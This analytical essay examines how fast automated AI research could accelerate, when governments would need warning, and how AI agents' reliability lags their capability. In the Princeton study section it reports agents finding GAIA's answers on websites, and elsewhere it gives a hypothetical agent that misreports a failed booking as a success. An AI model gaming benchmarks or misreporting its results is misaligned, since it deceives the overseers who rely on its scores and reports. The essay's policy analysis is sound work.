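The central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, a company needs about 65% more researchers after each doubling of software quality just to keep up its pace. Full automation gives it 100% more. The surplus raises the pace by 31%, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training. The rest follows by multiplication:

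| Doubling | Length in months | Months since full automation | Software quality (start = 1) | Pace (start = 1) | Months left until the end of the ninth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 4 | 1.7 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 16 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.1 | 32 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 15.2 | 64 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.1 | 128 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
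| 8 | 0.7 | 16.8 | 256 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 512 | 11.4 | 0 |

The pace passes ten times its starting value during the ninth doubling, about 17 months after full automation. The last four doublings together take about three months, less time than the first doubling alone.

### When the alarm would have to come

Suppose that the danger arrives at the end of the ninth doubling and that a government needs six months to respond. An alarm at the end of the third doubling would leave 6.8 months, but one at the end of the fourth would leave only 4.8, so the end of the third is the last of these points at which an alarm would come in time. Software is eight times better by then, but the pace of progress has only a little more than doubled, so the government would have to act long before the most dramatic part of the acceleration.

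Reporting delays leave governments less time to act. If companies reported once a quarter, news of a doubling could arrive three months late, and the second doubling would be the last one that governments could act on in time. A government that needed a year to respond would have to act on the first, and one that needed a year and a half would have to start before full automation.

There is a simple rule behind these dates. Call the growth rate g. The model implies that g itself grows as

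dg/dt = (λ−β) × g²

and the solution reaches infinity about 19 months after full automation. When the pace has doubled, half of the 19 months is left, and when it has risen tenfold, a tenth is left. Nobody expects infinite progress, so the formula must fail at some point before then. While it holds, though, waiting for stronger evidence is expensive. An official who waits to see the pace double again loses half of the remaining time.

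The example makes the large assumptions that AI does all the research from the first day, that computing power and data never limit progress, and that λ and β stay the same through a 512-fold improvement. It also assumes that research starts at today's pace, although a company that had just gained millions of automated researchers would presumably start faster.

### How uncertain the dates are

The values of λ and β come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They compared growth in published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with improvements in software efficiency in three fields of AI. Their main result is the ratio λ/β, called r, which measures the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below.

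The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are very wide: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The last two include values at which progress slows. With β held at 1.01, an r of 0.73 would make each doubling take longer than the last, and nine doublings would take about eight years. An r of 3.2 would raise the pace tenfold in about five months, so a government that needed six months to respond would be too late even if it learned of full automation on the first day.

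Counting papers also has obvious faults. For example, a count of papers about language misses the work on computer vision techniques that language models rely on. The formula comes from economies in which research effort grew by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill doubt that it still works when effort grows by orders of magnitude, partly because some discoveries have to be made in sequence, however many researchers there are.

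The length of the first doubling is uncertain too. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives estimates of efficiency gains from threefold to sixfold a year. Chan and colleagues' 4.5 months corresponds to slightly more than sixfold. At threefold, the first doubling would take 7.6 months, and all the doublings in the table would take 29 months. A government that needed six months could then wait for the fourth doubling.

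Papers on this subject use r for different quantities. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) defines it as 1 + λ − β, while Chan and colleagues define it as λ/β. Both quantities have a critical value of 1, and both happen to equal 1.39 in the worked example. But the ratio determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how abruptly. If λ and β were both half as large, λ/β would still be 1.39, but Ord's r would fall to about 1.2 and the tenfold speed-up would take 32 months instead of 17. A lower λ is plausible, because in the economic model as Ord describes it, λ should be at most 1, since researchers get in each other's way. The example's λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe as a general rule.

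### Generation time

Ord mainly objects to the formula's smoothness, because it assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. But a company has to finish an AI system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. He compares it to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps short enough to ignore, whereas the steps in AI development can take months.

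Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(improvement per generation)

A company whose systems improve twofold every three months and one whose systems improve fourfold every six months have the same doubling time. But outsiders get twice as many chances to examine the first company's systems.

Ord uses this distinction to ask when growth could head for a vertical asymptote, a date before which capability would exceed every finite level. He proves that the generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit in before the date, and that the improvements must add up without limit. Generation times of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on meet the first requirement because they add up to one year. Times of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but they don't meet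 it because their sum grows without limit.

A bigger improvement per round can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total improvement by that date is finite. Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. Some loops are very fast, such as an AI rewriting the software around itself in seconds, but they change only a small part of what makes a system capable and would soon stop producing gains. Training a new model takes months, and developing a new kind of chipmaking machine takes decades.

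If every round of improvement brings the same percentage gain but rounds can't get shorter than some minimum length, progress starts out exponential at the speed of human research. It accelerates as the rounds get shorter, becomes exponential again at a much faster rate once they reach the minimum, and levels off as the possible improvements run out. Genewein and colleagues also expect frictions to eventually turn such growth into an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows when the frictions would take hold.

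Progress could be fast even without a vertical asymptote. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year. Suppose the worked example had a three-month floor, so that the company replaced its AI researchers only that often, when a new generation was ready. With everything else the same, the pace would take about 27 months to rise tenfold, instead of 17. A government that needed six months to act before then could wait until the seventh generation was finished, after 21 months. But each generation would bring a larger change than the last. The first generation's work improves software quality by 40%, while the ninth's multiplies it by three and a half.

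Outsiders can test each new generation of AI, see what goes wrong when people use it and compare it with the previous one. Ord warns that larger jumps per release would remove society's opportunity to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Suppose a warning sign appears when software is twice as good as today's, and a serious danger when it is three times as good. If each generation is 40% better than the last, one of them will fall between the two levels. A generation 3.5 times as good as the last could pass both levels at once, and nobody would have used a system that showed only the warning sign.

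Shorter generations create the opposite problem. Outsiders get many chances to observe progress, but each comes too soon after the last for them to act on what they saw. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times, which would at least show which of these problems was developing.

He also doubts that measurements could show whether an explosion in his mathematical sense was under way. The answer depends on the whole future path, and near the threshold, differences too small to measure lead to very different outcomes. This is another reason for governments to decide in advance to act at a measurable level, such as a particular pace of progress, rather than wait for proof that the acceleration will continue.

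### What could slow the loop down

AI systems that do research need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. If the number of AI systems doing research grew a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, most of these systems might spend their time waiting for results.

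How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues read the data as suggesting that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software wouldn't remove the limit, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. That conclusion does not follow if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Small experiments have predicted the results of larger ones, but some methods work well only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on whether more thinking can replace experiments inconclusive.

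Ho and Whitfill calculate an intermediate case, in which adding researchers always helps but helps less if computing power stays fixed. Because computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, this assumption divides the returns by three. All the central estimates then fall below 1, and the acceleration in the table would not sustain itself. This is the most serious challenge to the worked example because it requires only a moderate dependence on chips.

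Returns below 1 could still allow a large burst at the start. A forum post with a confusingly similar title, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, examines a formula with a stricter limit:

research effort = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is labour, K is computing power and the equal weights are the simplest choice. With ρ at −0.2 and K fixed, even unlimited labour can raise research effort by at most a factor of 2⁵ = 32, in line with the post's figure of about 30 for the pace of progress. Diminishing returns would then slow progress down. But this limit is well above the tenfold pace at which the table ends, so the slowdown might come too late to protect anyone.

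Tasks that AI cannot do are another possible brake. Cunningham and colleagues show how this works when a system depends on two processes whose costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If AI improves only the second process, the first still requires the same resources. Suppose the first accounts for a tenth of the total. Even unlimited improvement in the second would then raise overall efficiency at most tenfold, or slightly more than three doublings. In the table, the acceleration would stop just when a government with a six-month response time had to decide whether to act. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and consider them likely, since AI is already better at some parts of research than at others. An official could not easily distinguish a spurt from the start of an explosion, and might impose costly restrictions on progress that was about to slow anyway.

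There is little evidence on which tasks will resist automation. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could produce an explosion even if such tasks slow progress. The result doesn't show that automation will be that fast.

Training also takes time. Frontier runs can last three months or more, which is longer than each doubling in the table from the third onwards. To keep to the schedule, a company would have to shorten its runs or keep improving the same model after its main training. Both are possible to some extent, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either could go. If the AI systems doing the research were unreliable and people had to check their work, that would add more delay.

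Data may limit some abilities more than others. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. That matters less in mathematics and programming, where models can learn from problems with checkable answers. Much of AI research also has fast feedback, while biologists often have to wait for laboratory results. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a self-sustaining acceleration in easily checked work is more likely in the near term than one across all abilities. The stages leading to an AI with dangerous hacking skills could then be much shorter than those leading to one with dangerous biology skills.

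### Whether the loop can already sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure how strong the loop is today. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI alone is enough to keep speeding up AI progress, with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. In their model this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

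return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better software

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They take the relation between software efficiency and capability from Epoch's Capabilities Index, where one extra point corresponds to about 15% more efficient software. Since the return to research is about 1, a company needs about 15% more research effort for that gain. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point of capability adds more than 15% to research effort.

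The best available estimate is that each additional point makes engineers about 9% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to the 9% figure. The threshold would require a gain of roughly tenfold.

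Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value was probably further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, and they think the latest gains are larger. The threshold is also uncertain, and would fall to about 11% if the return to research were 1.4 instead of 1. In a 2026 note for METR, two of these researchers called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

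This result is compatible with the near-doubling of progress that METR measured at Anthropic. AI assistance, like a better microscope, can make research faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

### Before or after full automation

Any usable checkpoints after full automation would come early, and there may be none. In the worked example, a government that needs six months to respond has about ten months to raise the alarm, but only because the example starts from today's pace of research. Partial automation would probably have raised that pace already. If the pace had doubled by the time AI took over all the research, it would reach ten times today's level in 7.6 months instead of 17, and the government would have about seven weeks to notice. If it had tripled, 4.4 months would be left, so even an alarm raised at full automation would come too late.

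By the table's dates, a regulator that could halt a training run within a month could wait until the seventh doubling.

The stages before full automation should last longer because people still limit the pace, but they may not last very long. Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's time horizons to suggest that AI could complete research projects of several months by the middle of 2028, about a year and a half after the end of 2026. That is enough time for a six-month response and possibly for a new law. But a government would have to act on weaker evidence, while the loop still couldn't sustain itself and economists disagreed about whether it ever would.

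If computing power tightly limits progress, the stages after full automation could last for years, and governments could wait for better evidence. They can't count on that, because AI companies hold most of the data needed to settle the question. A government that needs more than a few months to act can rely only on checkpoints before full automation, which leave it time whether or not the later stages are slow.

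## How reliability differs from capability and how far it lags

Until AI takes over AI research, most people will judge its progress by the products they can buy, and a product has to work almost every time. Companies may therefore have systems that can do a job long before they can sell a service that does it.

Capability is what an AI system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does those things, and how limited the damage is when it fails. For example, an AI agent that is given dates and a budget, then chooses and pays for flights and a hotel, might book the same trip correctly in seven of ten attempts. That agent is capable of booking the trip, and seven out of ten would be a respectable benchmark score, but no travel agency could stay in business with it, especially if the failures included non-refundable tickets to the wrong city.

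### At least once or every time

Researchers measure the difference by running the same task several times. They write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For the booking agent, p is 0.7:

| Attempts (k) | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
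|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 49% |
| 3 | 97% | 34% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 3% |

The relevant column depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can recognise a success. A programmer with a good automatic test can run the agent five times and keep the version that passes, but a traveller whose card is charged for every attempt needs every attempt to be right.

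The table assumes that failures are random. Suppose instead that an agent always books seven of ten kinds of trip correctly and always gets the other three wrong, perhaps because they need a visa. Its average score is also 70%, but both columns would stay at 70% however many attempts it made. It can do fewer things than the agent that fails at random, yet it is easier to use because customers can learn which trips to give it.

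### The Princeton study

An average score cannot tell these two agents apart. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured what such scores leave out. The Princeton group, which includes Narayanan, released the study in February 2026 and later revised it for a machine-learning conference. It borrows from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, and divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

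- Consistency (four metrics) covers whether repeated runs of a task produce the same result, follow the same steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness (three metrics) covers how well performance holds up when a tool fails, a database changes its date format or a user rephrases a request.
- Predictability (three metrics) covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
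- Safety (two metrics) covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are.

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the group used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that had no known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded instructions, changed data formats and injected faults with a probability of 20%.

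They calculate outcome consistency as

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs on task t that succeed. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The erratic booking agent would score 0.16 and the one with fixed strengths and weaknesses would score 1. The metric captures repeatability and gives no credit for success, so an agent that fails every task also scores 1. Nor is it completely independent of accuracy. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs cannot score below 0.36, whereas one that succeeds in half of them can score 0.

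Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* gives twelve agents consistency scores from 0.52 to 0.72. The agent with 20% accuracy scored 0.72, while the one with 75% accuracy scored 0.64. With five runs per task, a score of 0.64 means that between 38% and 56% of tasks had both successes and failures. The more accurate agent was far more useful, but its users would often have got a different result if they had asked again.

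The study mainly found that 24 months of releases brought large gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where the agent has a limited set of actions, and barely on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they did not become noticeably better at telling which tasks they had failed. For example, an agent that reports 70% confidence in every booking and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a customer decide which bookings to check. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to attempt a task and so vary more between runs.

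How small the gains in reliability look depends partly on the scale. The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, it ranges from 0.69 for an agent with 17% accuracy to 0.87 for one with 75%. The second agent's shortfall from a perfect reliability score is 58% smaller than the first's, and its failure rate is 70% smaller, so on this measure reliability lags accuracy by less than the raw scores suggest. The scale is a weaker explanation for the result on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

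The study added both models after its first version. The revision also corrected the consistency formula, which had scored any task with mixed results as zero, and blocked three ways for agents to find GAIA's answers. Some agents had gone straight to websites that hosted them. The overall trend remained after these changes. The evidence still comes from two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and Princeton has not reported results for later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

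### A half-life for AI agents

METR's time horizons offer another way to measure the gap, because the same model has a shorter horizon at a higher success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for how much shorter. He assumed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a human. Its chance of success then falls by half with every additional stretch of a fixed length, much as a radioactive substance decays:

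success rate = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

Here t is the human time for the task and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, which is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from

Tₚ = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

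The rule would hold if a long task were a chain of small steps, each equally likely to go wrong, and any one failure ruined the task. If it did hold, that would suggest agents are poor at noticing and repairing their own mistakes. Ord presented the rule as a rough starting point that fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

METR's measurements for three models allow a direct comparison:

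| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon expected from the rule | 80% horizon measured | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 3.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 10.7 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 times |

All three gaps are wider than the 3.1 times the rule implies, though for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the difference is within the noise. The rule overstates the 80% horizon more than threefold for Opus 4.5 and by at least two-thirds for Mythos. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had already reported gaps of four to six times across models.

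A rival model fits the data slightly better. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats each attempt like a chess game between the agent and the task, with the task's length, t, measuring its strength as an opponent. On the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of success would be T₅₀/(T₅₀ + t), which makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon. That ratio matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's almost exactly but is still far from Opus 4.5's.

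### What the wider gap means

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that an agent's risk of failure per minute is constant. He now thinks the risk falls as the agent gets further into a task. If so, agents would do worse than the half-life rule predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, and better on longer ones.

The same gap can appear even if the risk of failure stays constant during each task, as Ord noted in a footnote to a 2025 paper. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the rest, because some kinds of work suit it better. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon would be about 3 hours 14 minutes, almost five times its 80% horizon of 41 minutes. The gap arises because the harder tasks lower the success rate even at short lengths and the easier ones keep it up at long lengths.

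Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's published curves cannot distinguish these explanations, however precise the measurements are. Running each task several times can help. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task four times out of four as to complete a four-hour task once. The horizon for succeeding four times out of four should then be four times shorter than the ordinary one, even if some tasks are harder than others, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. Zhao cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría that found it is only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

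Failures therefore cluster on particular tasks more than a constant risk of failure would imply. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because METR's suite includes tasks that are much too easy or much too hard for any given model.

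In the repeated runs, Zhao found no model whose failure risk clearly fell during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the risk seemed to rise, which could mean that mistakes compound or that longer tasks become difficult faster for AI than for people. This is weak evidence against Ord's revised view. It depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in the newer results it disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people on. The work is also a single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics.

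The half-life rule therefore fails as a formula for converting one horizon into another, and nobody has established why. The uncertainty grows at the success rates that products need. For Opus 4.5, the rule gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. METR fits a different curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

The two measured horizons imply a β of about 0.58, and extending the resulting curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about seven seconds. Neither figure is very trustworthy, because METR says it has too few tasks to measure horizons confidently even at 95%.

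The clustering also affects what an 80% horizon means. An agent could reach it by reliably solving the same 80% of tasks and failing the rest, or by having an 80% chance of solving each task. A wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons shows that success is uneven, but a customer also needs to know whether the agent always fails on the same tasks.

### A separate property or a stricter standard

METR's early data support the view that reliability is just capability measured at a stricter standard. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. About 14 months after models could do a task half the time, later models could do it 80% of the time. Mythos is evidence that large gains at the stricter standard can come quickly. Its 80% horizon is almost seven times that of Opus 4.5, released less than six months earlier, although METR changed its set of tasks in between.

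Capability and reliability do merge at perfect accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is automatically consistent, but they reply that current agents are far from that limit and that researchers keep writing harder tests. Below that limit, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to anyone who relies on them. One booking agent might stop and ask for help whenever it is about to fail, while another buys the wrong ticket and reports success. If both complete 99% of bookings, raising the required rate to 99.9% would not reveal this difference.

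The evidence suggests that reliability has two parts. The first is how often a system succeeds, which is capability measured against a stricter standard. It tends to rise with capability, but the lag varies. The second is knowing when the system will fail and keeping the damage small when it does. This is partly separate from capability and can stay flat while capability rises, as the recognition of failed tasks did on GAIA.

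A stricter reliability standard would delay when people who judge AI by the products on sale see what it can do, though they could estimate the delay. Under the half-life rule and METR's original trend, AI would complete a task 99% of the time about four years after it could complete it half the time. The delay would be about 22 months at the newer trend of tenfold growth a year, and about two months if progress were ten times faster still. Even with a shorter delay, the tasks AI could do half the time would still be about 70 times as long as those it could do 99% of the time.

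If reliability is separate from capability, the observer cannot make that estimate. The absence of a trustworthy booking agent might mean that AI is not very capable, or that it is highly capable but nobody has solved the problem of its unpredictable mistakes. Solving it could bring many products to market at once without a matching jump in capability.

Coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because programmers review the output before it takes effect. AI customer-service agents that issue refunds on their own have no such check, so companies must wait until they are more reliable to sell them. An official who looked only at unattended services would therefore underestimate AI's capabilities more than an official who watched programmers use it.

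Products are also weak evidence of what AI can do when one success is enough. An AI agent with a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt would have a 92% chance of getting in at least once in 50 independent attempts. If failures cluster as they do in METR's data, repeated attempts on one well-defended network would help less, but an attacker could try others. No company could sell a service that fails 19 times out of 20, so the ability could become dangerous years before a comparable product reached the market.

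## How reliability could hold back or speed up an intelligence explosion

When an AI company uses its own systems for research, their mistakes slow the work, and a long project has many steps where they can make one. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the steps fail independently, the agent will complete a chain of 69 steps about half the time (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5) and a project of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

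Such a project can still succeed if people check the work along the way. If a researcher reviews it every 20 steps and sends back any stretch that contains a mistake, each attempt at a stretch succeeds 82% of the time and the whole project takes about 61 reviews. An agent that worked ten times as fast but made as many mistakes per step would still need 61. An agent that made a tenth as many mistakes per step could go 200 steps between reviews, and the project would take about six. Each review would take longer, so the saving in people's time would be less than tenfold, but still large.

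Unreliability could hold back an intelligence explosion by making AI researchers depend on people. In the growth model of full automation, research labour rises in proportion to software quality. But if every project has to wait for a person, extra AI researchers mostly add to the queue.

### One or two missing abilities

Narayanan calls the difference between what AI can do and what it can do reliably the capability-reliability gap. In a 2025 discussion with him, Cotra said she would frame it differently. She thought that one or two abilities still below human level probably explained most of the unreliability, and her candidates were noticing and correcting one's own errors and learning from a few examples. She worried about a false story in which AI already has excellent abilities and companies only have to collect huge amounts of data to raise reliability from 99% to 99.9% and so on.

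People also make slips all day. They finish long projects because they see the wrong date on the confirmation page and change it. If *e* is the chance of an error at each step and *c* is the share of errors that the agent repairs before they do damage, then

steps at 50% success ≈ 0.69 / (e × (1 − c))

With an error rate of 1% per step, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | Errors left per 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
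|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 50% | 5 | 138 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 693 | 37% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 6,931 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 69,314 | 99% |

Raising *c* from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the workable chain of steps ten times longer, the same increase as raising it from zero to 0.9. A test of error correction would show a gain of only nine points, but a customer with a 1,000-step job would see the agent go from usually failing to usually succeeding.

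The arithmetic supports Cotra's argument less than it seems to. An agent that goes from repairing 90% of its errors to repairing 99% leaves a tenth as many unrepaired, which could be as hard to achieve as any other tenfold reduction in errors. Her argument also depends on catching mistakes being a general skill. If it works equally well in law, travel booking and programming, a company has to improve it only once to make many products dependable together. Otherwise, the company still has to do the slow work of improving reliability in each field separately.

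Narayanan replied that he had never claimed the gap must close slowly. He thinks it most likely will, but "it's not logically required". At the time, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power could solve reliability without new ideas. He also recalled that when GPT-4 came out, people expected dependable assistants almost immediately because they thought only capability was missing. They then ran into other obstacles, including cost, missing context and prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page or in an email hijacks the agent. Better self-correction would not remove all of these obstacles.

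The two did agree on what would count as evidence. Cotra asked about an agent that could plan a wedding reliably but, because it triple-checked everything, was too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said this would be very convincing, since he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. If he is right, reliability could first appear in an expensive laboratory demonstration, and outsiders who judged AI only by affordable products would miss it.

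### Errors that checking does not catch

The table assumes that errors are independent and that the agent is equally likely to repair each one. Suppose instead that a tenth of its errors come from a firm misunderstanding, and that it can't detect these by rereading its work. It can then repair at most 90% of its errors, so its chain can't exceed 693 steps, however good it becomes at catching the rest. Other copies of the same model would share the misunderstanding, so adding them as reviewers wouldn't help much.

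Errors can also cluster on particular projects. Suppose an agent makes no errors on nine projects out of ten and fails at 10% of the steps on the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes 90% of 69-step projects instead of 50%. If it tried a bad project ten more times, the chance of even one success would be less than 1%. So for a given average error rate, clustering improves the results on long projects but makes retries nearly useless on the ones that fail. The repeated runs in METR's data show a good deal of clustering, which is a reason not to rely on either calculation for exact predictions.

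### Why research can use agents that customers cannot

An automatic check makes an unreliable agent much more useful. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a program can check whether it succeeded, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 97% (1 − 0.7^10). An agent that stops as soon as it succeeds needs just over three attempts on average. The failed attempts use computing power, but the check keeps them from reaching customers.

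AI research has more of these checks than most work. Chan and colleagues describe it as mainly digital, with many clear measures of success. A program can measure whether new code runs faster or whether a training method gets a better score from the same computing power. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the benchmark's ceiling fifteen months later.

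Whether retries help depends heavily on the quality of the check. Suppose the check wrongly passes 5% of bad solutions. If the agent solves the problem 30% of the time, about 90% of the solutions that pass are right. On a harder problem that it solves 3% of the time, only 38% are right, so the same check is unreliable on the difficult work a company most wants help with. A software patch, for example, can pass every test and still be rejected by the program's maintainers because it is unreadable or breaks something the tests don't cover. Chan and colleagues caution that AI systems that do well on benchmarks don't always make people more productive in practice.

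If checks are good enough for most AI research, companies could automate it while the agents they sell still make mistakes on tasks such as booking flights. Kokotajlo expects something similar. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that works on AI risk, that companies are aiming to automate AI research before other professions such as law. He thinks most people will still be doing their jobs in much the same way when superintelligence arrives inside those companies. In that case, outsiders who took unreliable products as proof that AI was far from doing research would be badly wrong.

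By contrast, Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating research and development is not sufficient for general superintelligence, even if progress on checkable research is fast. Reed, like Narayanan, thinks some abilities come only from slow and expensive use in the real world. If so, a company could have superhuman AI for programming and mathematics and still have to wait years for AI that could run a hospital. This argument rests on principle rather than measurement. It also offers limited reassurance, because an AI that can't run a hospital could still be dangerous in computer security.

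### How much help research agents still need

Evidence from inside the companies shows that the research is not yet automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for each working day of human effort. But over the preceding six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents also did very little of the high-level planning.

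OpenAI reported that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, but these rates include tasks on which a person stepped in. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam looked at unaided success instead. He read from OpenAI's chart that agents needed no help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and that their 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes. The results for July were similar to those for the seven months as a whole. METR had measured an 80% horizon of about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's own tasks, twelve times as long.

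Naam concludes that real AI research is at least an order of magnitude harder than benchmarks suggest, though he grants that the two sets of tasks are not alike. If an agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and failures are independent, it will complete ten in a row only 11% of the time, which is far from the reliability needed to run a project for months.

However, the flat line may understate progress. A researcher may step in to save ten minutes or because they changed their mind, even if the agent hasn't failed. OpenAI also found that its researchers delegated longer and higher-level work as the year went on, so a 15-minute task in July may have been harder than one in January. In addition, an automated classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, leaving out those with uncertain outcomes. So while the chart is good evidence that people were still closely involved, it is weak evidence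 that the agents had stopped improving.

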